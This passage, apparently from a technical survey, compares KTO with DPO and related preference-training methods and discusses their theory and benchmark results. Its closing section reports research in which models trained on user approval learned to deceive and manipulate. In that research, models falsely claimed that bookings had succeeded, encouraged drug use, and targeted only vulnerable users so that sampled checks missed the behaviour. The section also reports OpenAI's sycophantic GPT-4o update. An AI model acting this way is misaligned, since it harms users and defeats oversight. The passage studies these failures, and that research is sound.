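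The theorem also compares the policy at which DPO would stop with the direction in which KTO starts to move, which are different things. Both methods start in the same direction, and in the 60–40 example DPO's initial push towards the majority answer is twice as strong as KTO's, counting both of KTO's labels for each pair. The important difference is that DPO has a stopping point that depends on the size of the majority, while KTO's gradient keeps favoring the majority answer, though ever more weakly. With no other data pulling against it, KTO would eventually give nearly all of the probability to an answer that 60 percent of people prefer.

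KTO's result is better if the 40 percent clicked the wrong button, but if they have different tastes, KTO discards their preferences. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that favoring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also present the theorem as evidence that KTO handles intransitive feedback better, but preferences can be intransitive only among three or more answers, and the theorem covers only two.

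### Learning from labels as classification

Jung and colleagues start from a familiar machine learning task. A binary classifier takes an example and predicts which of two labels it has. If the policy's implied reward is the classifier's score, then $\sigma(\beta h(y))$ is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. The usual way to train such a classifier is binary cross-entropy, which penalizes it by the negative log of the probability it gave to the correct label. Their main theorem connects this loss to DPO. Writing $a = \beta h(y_w)$ for the scaled reward of the preferred answer and $b = \beta h(y_l)$ for that of the rejected one,

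$$-\log \sigma(a - b) \;<\; -\log \sigma(a) - \log \sigma(-b)$$

The left side is the DPO loss for a pair, and the right side is the cross-entropy for the same two answers with separate labels. The left side equals $\log(1 + e^{b-a})$, and the right side multiplies out to $\log(1 + e^{b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b})$, which is larger because the last two terms are positive. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the cross-entropy is 0.63. Reducing the cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classifier never compares two answers.

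This upper bound can be far above the DPO loss. Suppose training has made both answers less probable, so that $a = -1$ and $b = -3$. The gap between them is still 2 and the DPO loss is still 0.13, but the cross-entropy is now 1.36, mostly because the classifier predicts a thumbs-down for the preferred answer. Jung and colleagues fix this by subtracting the midpoint of the two rewards, here −2, from both. The rewards become 1 and −1, and the cross-entropy returns to 0.63. They prove that the midpoint minimizes the extra terms, which is why their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), uses a midpoint as its baseline. This gives an algebraic reason for using a reference point that doesn't depend on how people perceive gains.

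The theorem assumes both answers belong to the same prompt. In real feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers may come from different kinds of prompts. The average losses for the two labels then no longer add up to an average over pairs.

The bound does not apply to KTO, which uses $\sigma$ where BCO uses $\log \sigma$. With both class weights set to 1, KTO's loss on two answers cannot exceed 2, while DPO's loss has no upper limit. For example, if $a = -3$, $b = 3$, and KTO's reference point is zero, the DPO loss is 6.0 and the KTO loss is 1.9. An upper bound also would not explain how KTO could do better than DPO. Jung and colleagues caution that minimizing a bound isn't always the same as minimizing the original loss.

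KTO can still be interpreted simply as a classifier. With equal class weights, its loss on an answer is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the annotator did not choose. This explains some resistance to noise without prospect theory. If annotators click the wrong button at random 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the loss on the correct labels, so for a fixed reference point the same policy minimizes both losses. Cross-entropy lacks this property because it penalizes a confident prediction very heavily when the prediction disagrees with a wrong label.

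### Where KTO fell behind

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara. They repeated each run with three random seeds and used GPT-4o as the judge. KTO beat SFT but generally did worse than DPO, while BCO performed about as well as DPO.

They then used HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people had rated for helpfulness, counting the top score as a thumbs-up and everything lower as a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO did so only on the two small ones. In another test, they started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the models' win rates in percent on two benchmarks of open-ended prompts. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length, and Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts.

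| Method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

Qwen scored about 3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 after KTO than before it. The margins of error on Arena-Hard are about 2 points either way, so several of the differences there could be due to chance.

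Jung and colleagues attribute KTO's weaker results to its reference point, which fell to zero early in a Llama training run on Capybara and stayed there. They argue that a model can't learn much unless the average implied reward of the answers in the data becomes negative, and that a reference point that can't go below zero limits this. KTO ended up much closer to the reference model than DPO and BCO did. Plain cross-entropy, with its reference point set to zero, also stayed close and did worse than DPO. It differs from BCO only in the reference point, so comparing the two gives good evidence that using the midpoint as the reference point, as BCO does, helps a logarithmic loss.

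The evidence against KTO itself is weaker, because KTO's settings were poor. All methods shared a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in the HelpSteer2 comparison across four models. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise starting KTO at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 10 and 25 times as high, and say that its best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. A rate that is too low would also leave a model close to where it started. This objection to the settings isn't decisive, though, because Ethayarajh and colleagues ran KTO at DPO's default rate in most of their own experiments, and it still did well.

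The class weights in the HelpSteer2 comparison look like a bigger problem. Only 39 percent of the labels were thumbs-up, so KTO's developers would have advised giving desirable answers more weight. But Jung and colleagues report setting the weight on undesirable answers to 1.58. Unless that is an error in the paper, desirable answers had about 0.4 times the total weight of undesirable ones, whereas the recommended ratio is at least 1. For BCO, they corrected the imbalance by repeating thumbs-up examples. The weighting problem doesn't affect the results on UltraFeedback and Capybara, where the two classes were equal in size.

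In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the reference point as the main difference between KTO and BCO. They build on BCO to imitate individual users' writing, with the user's own texts as positive examples and other people's as negative ones. They track the average reward of each group separately so that the midpoint doesn't drift towards the negative examples, which far outnumber the positive ones.

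### Adding the second half of prospect theory

KTO uses prospect theory's value function but not its account of how people perceive probability. In that account, people give extreme outcomes more weight than their probability warrants and moderate outcomes less. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with a 60 percent chance of winning $50 and a 20 percent chance of winning $100. A typical person might treat these chances as 50 and 30 percent.

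They use this distortion to explain why online training, in which the policy keeps generating new answers, usually works better than offline training on a fixed dataset. They argue that people judge a model by what they think it is likely to produce, and that the policy's new answers resemble this perceived distribution more closely than old answers from other models do. They also prove that PPO's clipping is a special case of a sampling procedure based on human probability weighting.

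PPO's clipping is only loosely linked to human perception. In the version of the procedure derived from prospect theory, a random threshold decides which tokens to reject, and one parameter of the threshold's distribution lies between 0 and 1, as it does for most people. The proof recovers clipping by letting that parameter grow without limit, so that the threshold is no longer random. Clipping therefore belongs to the same mathematical family, but at settings that don't describe human perception.

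The theory led to two changes that developers can make to DPO, KTO or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a simpler relative of PPO). The first is to update the reference model during training. Every $k$ steps, after computing the loss but before updating the policy, the software copies the policy's weights into the reference model. At $k = 1$, the reference model is always one update behind the policy. The second is to clip each token's probability ratio to between about 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. For KTO, the software also clips the ratios used to estimate the reference point.

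Liu and colleagues tested the changes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with instruction-following data. Online versions of the three losses had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. With the two changes, all three losses, including KTO, did significantly better on the same offline data and about as well as online training. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human* reports that the share of comparisons won rose from just over 15 percent to roughly 25 percent. For GRPO, the modified offline training was more than six times faster than online training but took about twice as long as ordinary offline training.

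Most of the gain came from updating the reference model. Liu and colleagues justify this step by saying that the standard for judging a model should change as the model improves. That idea is about reference points and has little to do with probability weighting. Clipping, which does come from probability weighting, was still needed to close the remaining gap.

Frequent updates also change the effect of KTO's curve. At $k = 1$, an answer's implied reward reflects only one training step, so it should stay near zero, where the curve is steepest. Almost every example then keeps nearly its full weight. If so, this version of KTO succeeds without neglecting hard examples, even though KTO's developers had offered that neglect as one reason the original method works.

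In a math experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO with the two changes reached the same accuracy as online GRPO, 59.3 percent, while generating new answers 64 times less often. Updating the reference model at every step made training collapse in this experiment, and $k$ had to be between 12 and 24.

Liu and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) say they observed the match with online training in experiments but have no formal guarantee of it. The match also depends on the data. When they trained with DPO on the quarter of the answers to which the starting model gave the lowest probability, the results were significantly worse. Developers may also have to retune the learning rate or the limit on gradient size. Liu and colleagues assume that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's answers in the same way they misjudge the probabilities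 of monetary gambles, because measuring these perceptions for every possible answer isn't feasible.

According to Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh notes that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, used a combination of online and humanline training on data from a slightly older copy of the model. Training on slightly old data is common in large reinforcement learning runs, so that description alone doesn't establish that GLM-5's developers adopted either of the two changes.

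## KTO against DPO, and its use in practice

KTO was designed to learn from individually labelled answers, which DPO cannot use, but most head-to-head tests have given both methods the same preference pairs. These tests show whether KTO is competitive when a developer could use either method, but they provide less evidence about how well it works with unpaired answers.

### Results from KTO's developers

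Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the Pythia and Llama models from their study of human-aware losses with both KTO and DPO, using DPO's default learning rate for both. GPT-4 judged the answers as in that study. After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion. On the Pythia models, the two methods did not differ significantly.

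Part of that lead arose because DPO without SFT made answers much longer, and the models rambled and invented further turns of the conversation. KTO kept answers at roughly their original length. The two larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO, so a developer could skip SFT for them.

Later runs suggest that the effect of skipping SFT before KTO depends on the model. Llama-3-8B scored 57.9 percent on the GSM8K math problems after KTO alone and 60.2 percent after SFT and KTO, with almost no difference on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 20.4 percent on BBH after KTO alone and 32.4 percent after SFT and KTO. The Qwen runs also used different values of $\beta$, so skipping SFT may not be the only cause of the gap.

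The most cited result comes from the same Zephyr-SFT and UltraFeedback setup as the tests of changes to the loss. For the last column, KTO was trained on only one answer from each pair, which is half the data.

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO, both answers | KTO, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
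| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TyDi QA (multilingual questions) | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended prompts) | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO did better than DPO on math, reasoning and open-ended answers, and about the same on exam questions and programming. It scored 5 points lower than DPO on TyDi QA. That gap disappeared when KTO was trained on one answer per prompt, but Ethayarajh and colleagues don't explain why.

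The researchers ran two more tests to check whether KTO depended on pairs. In the first, they discarded up to 90 percent of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B and kept all the undesirable ones. At 90 percent, there were ten undesirable answers for each desirable one, and the researchers set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still beat DPO trained on the complete pairs. But the remaining labels came from comparisons, so an "undesirable" answer was one that had lost to another answer, not necessarily one that a user disliked.

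The second test used OpenAssistant, a dataset with several independent answers to many of its prompts. Keeping one answer per prompt removed 72 percent of the training data. Mistral-7B trained with KTO on the remaining data won 63.1 percent of its comparisons, compared with 65.2 percent when trained with KTO on all the data and 60.0 percent when trained with DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the 3-point lead over DPO could be due to chance. The more useful finding is that removing most of the data lowered KTO's win rate by only about 2 points.

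Human judges saw a larger difference between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. Paid annotators compared the Mistral models' answers with the dataset's own answers in 214 conversations for each method, after the researchers had removed questions that needed expertise such as coding. The experiment did not compare KTO answers directly with DPO answers. The KTO model won 72.9 percent of its comparisons and the DPO model 62.1 percent, a statistically significant gap. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was 5 points and not significant. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on only about two-thirds of judgments, which is a reason for caution about every result in this field that relies on a model as judge.

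### Independent tests on paired data

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) made the broadest outside comparison in *SimPO*, which introduced a rival method for preference pairs. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. They tested it against eight other methods, including DPO and KTO, from four starting points.

The two starting models labeled "Base" below went through SFT on a public dataset and were then trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs. For the two "Instruct" models, the researchers had each model write five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

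| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, KTO | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | GSM8K before | GSM8K, KTO | GSM8K, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 13.1 | 15.1 | 28.1 | 38.5 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 24.5 | 26.8 | 40.5 | 38.8 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 14.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 33.1 | 40.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger reward model | 34.1 | 48.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 54.5 |

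DPO beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in every setting. The differences on the Mistral models are small enough to be noise, but those on the Llama models are not. SimPO beat both methods in every setting.

The math results favor KTO. The Mistral-Base row is close to a replication because it follows the same training recipe as Zephyr, and there KTO led DPO on GSM8K by 17 points, more than the 13.5 points its developers had found. The open-ended results did not replicate. Even without the length correction, DPO won 12.5 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons and KTO won 9.1 percent, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues had found KTO well ahead. On the Llama models, both methods lowered GSM8K scores, but KTO lowered them less.

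The last two rows show that switching to the stronger reward model raised DPO's win rate by 8 points and KTO's by 1. This fits what Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted, that DPO would do better when preferences are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory. However, the experiment did not measure noise directly.

KTO's settings may also have hurt its results. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, and Niklas Muennighoff, one of KTO's developers, advised them on reproducing KTO. But they tried learning rates only up to $1 \times 10^{-6}$, a fifth of the rate that KTO's developers recommend, and values of $\beta$ only up to 0.1. For models that already perform well, the developers recommend values above 0.1 and up to 0.5, and they used 0.25 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same doubt applies to the tests by Jung and colleagues.

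More recent comparisons found smaller differences. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, trained three models on their own solutions to math problems. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers dropped problems that a model always or never solved, so every remaining prompt had both kinds of answer and DPO could use it. Averaged over seven math benchmarks, the scores were:

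| Model | Before training | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.3 | 29.7 |

KTO does not show the large lead in math here that it had in the earlier tests. One possible reason is that these models trained on math, with labels checked by a program, whereas the earlier models gained math ability as a side effect of training on general conversations. The test also may not have used standard KTO. Oh and colleagues kept the class weights at 1 and defined the reference point as the average implied reward of the answers in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately avoid that average because answers chosen as good or bad examples tend to have unusually large rewards.

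In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find errors in translated text. The model proposed 256 sets of errors for each translation. They scored each set by its agreement with the others, then used the highest-scoring set as the desirable answer and the lowest-scoring as the undesirable one. KTO and DPO both used a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.5. Over three rounds of training, their scores never differed by more than 0.006 on the three main measures, which run from 0 to 1.

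The two methods differed more when the desirable answers came from human annotators and the undesirable ones from the untrained model. KTO scored 0.567 and DPO 0.518 at judging individual sentences. Both were much worse than plain SFT at ranking whole translation systems, where KTO scored 0.689, DPO 0.673 and SFT 0.826. Lyu and colleagues did not need KTO for its data format, since nearly every prompt came with two answers.

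### A test on single scored answers

Few researchers have compared KTO with another method designed for single answers. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, did so with a method called Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). Instead of cancelling the term $Z(x)$, as DPO does, DRO trains a second network, $V(x)$, to estimate it (as $\tau \log Z(x)$) for each prompt, and minimizes

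$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \tau\, h(y)\big)^2$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score that a person or model gave the answer, and $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$. Suppose an answer scored 1, the network estimates 0.4 for its prompt, and $\tau$ is 1. The loss is zero when $h(y) = 0.6$, so training moves the answer toward being about 1.8 times as probable as it was in the reference model. KTO has no such target for each prompt because it uses one reference point for the whole batch.

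The researchers trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback's scored answers. They treated each answer separately, though several could share a prompt. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4 percent of the time on the smaller model and 57.5 percent on the larger one.

However, DRO had more information to learn from, because it used the numerical scores while KTO received only a label for whether an answer scored above or below the average of its batch. The same answer could count as desirable in one batch and undesirable in another. Richemond and colleagues tried three values of KTO's $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 5) and found that the highest worked best, so a still higher value might have done better. They report varying the learning rate only for DRO. The main comparison did not include DPO, so it doesn't show whether collecting pairs would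 have been worth the cost.

### Choosing between the methods

A developer with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels should start with KTO or a close relative such as Binary Classifier Optimization. The case for KTO is strongest when one label is much rarer than the other.

If good preference pairs are already available, DPO is the safer default for a chat model. KTO is worth trying on the same pairs if the annotators often contradict each other, if training must not damage the model's math ability, or if the model hasn't gone through SFT. For a fair comparison, KTO's learning rate and $\beta$ need to be tuned separately. If the data contain detailed scores, reducing them to two labels loses information, and a method that uses the scores may do better.

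### Where developers have used KTO

The Archangel models and Hugging Face's TRL trainer made KTO easy to try. Some of the earliest users worked on math and reasoning, where checking an answer gives a right-or-wrong label. Microsoft researchers tried both KTO and DPO for Orca-Math (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic math problems. Training the model on its own labeled solutions raised its GSM8K score from 81.5 percent after SFT to 86.8 percent. A group led from Tsinghua University released Eurus-7B-KTO the same year. On the group's reasoning data, KTO improved the model while DPO made it worse, even though the data came in pairs.

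Li and colleagues extended KTO to diffusion image generators with Diffusion-KTO (2024). These models start from noise and remove it in many small steps, so the probability of the finished image is hard to compute. Diffusion-KTO therefore applies the value function to the individual steps, and it needs only a like or dislike for each image.

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in 2025, is a less direct example of KTO's use. Its developers used Anchored Preference Optimization, a family of losses by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. The family includes a loss closely related to KTO, but the developers trained on preference pairs.

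Most of the best-documented large open releases used methods other than KTO. Meta used DPO for Llama 3. The Allen Institute for AI, for Tülu 3, and Alibaba, for Qwen2.5, used DPO and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek built R1's reasoning ability mainly with GRPO, an online method. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, explain the appeal of online training in math and programming, where software can check a final answer or run the code. These checks produce the same kind of label KTO uses, but a developer who can check new answers automatically has less need to train on a fixed set of old ones.

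### Training on users' approval

The reactions of ordinary users are KTO's most attractive source of data, but training on them carries a risk that benchmarks don't measure. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and a model can get one by flattering or deceiving that user.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had a language model talk with users simulated by language models, and the simulated users rated the conversations. They then trained the first model with KTO on highly and poorly rated conversations, and repeated the cycle with the updated model. KTO is usually run on a fixed dataset, but in this setup training can strengthen a tactic that emerges in an earlier round.

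"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" used KTO to train models in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on whether to do something harmful, and political questions. Models learned harmful behavior in all four. In the booking setting, the model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the system had failed, since the user gave a rating before finding out. In one therapy-like conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine.

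In another experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognize these users from their messages and manipulated them, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

KTO tends to favor the majority preference on a given prompt, but this does not protect vulnerable users from manipulative answers. Their conversations are different prompts from other users', and the manipulative answers there may receive only thumbs-up labels.

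The researchers tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training data into each round, and they used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. Both helped in some settings, but neither was reliable, and sometimes the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often failed to reveal the problem.

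Williams, Carroll and colleagues attribute the manipulation to the feedback rather than to KTO. Any method that successfully trains a model to win approval gives it the same incentive to manipulate users. The experiments show that a model can learn to do this from ratings alone, with no instruction to deceive anyone. They can't show how often it would happen with real users, because the researchers designed the simulated users and decided how they would react to manipulation.

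In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company described a reinforcement learning process that combined several rewards, and did not report using KTO.

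OpenAI's automated evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had looked good before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company's checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.
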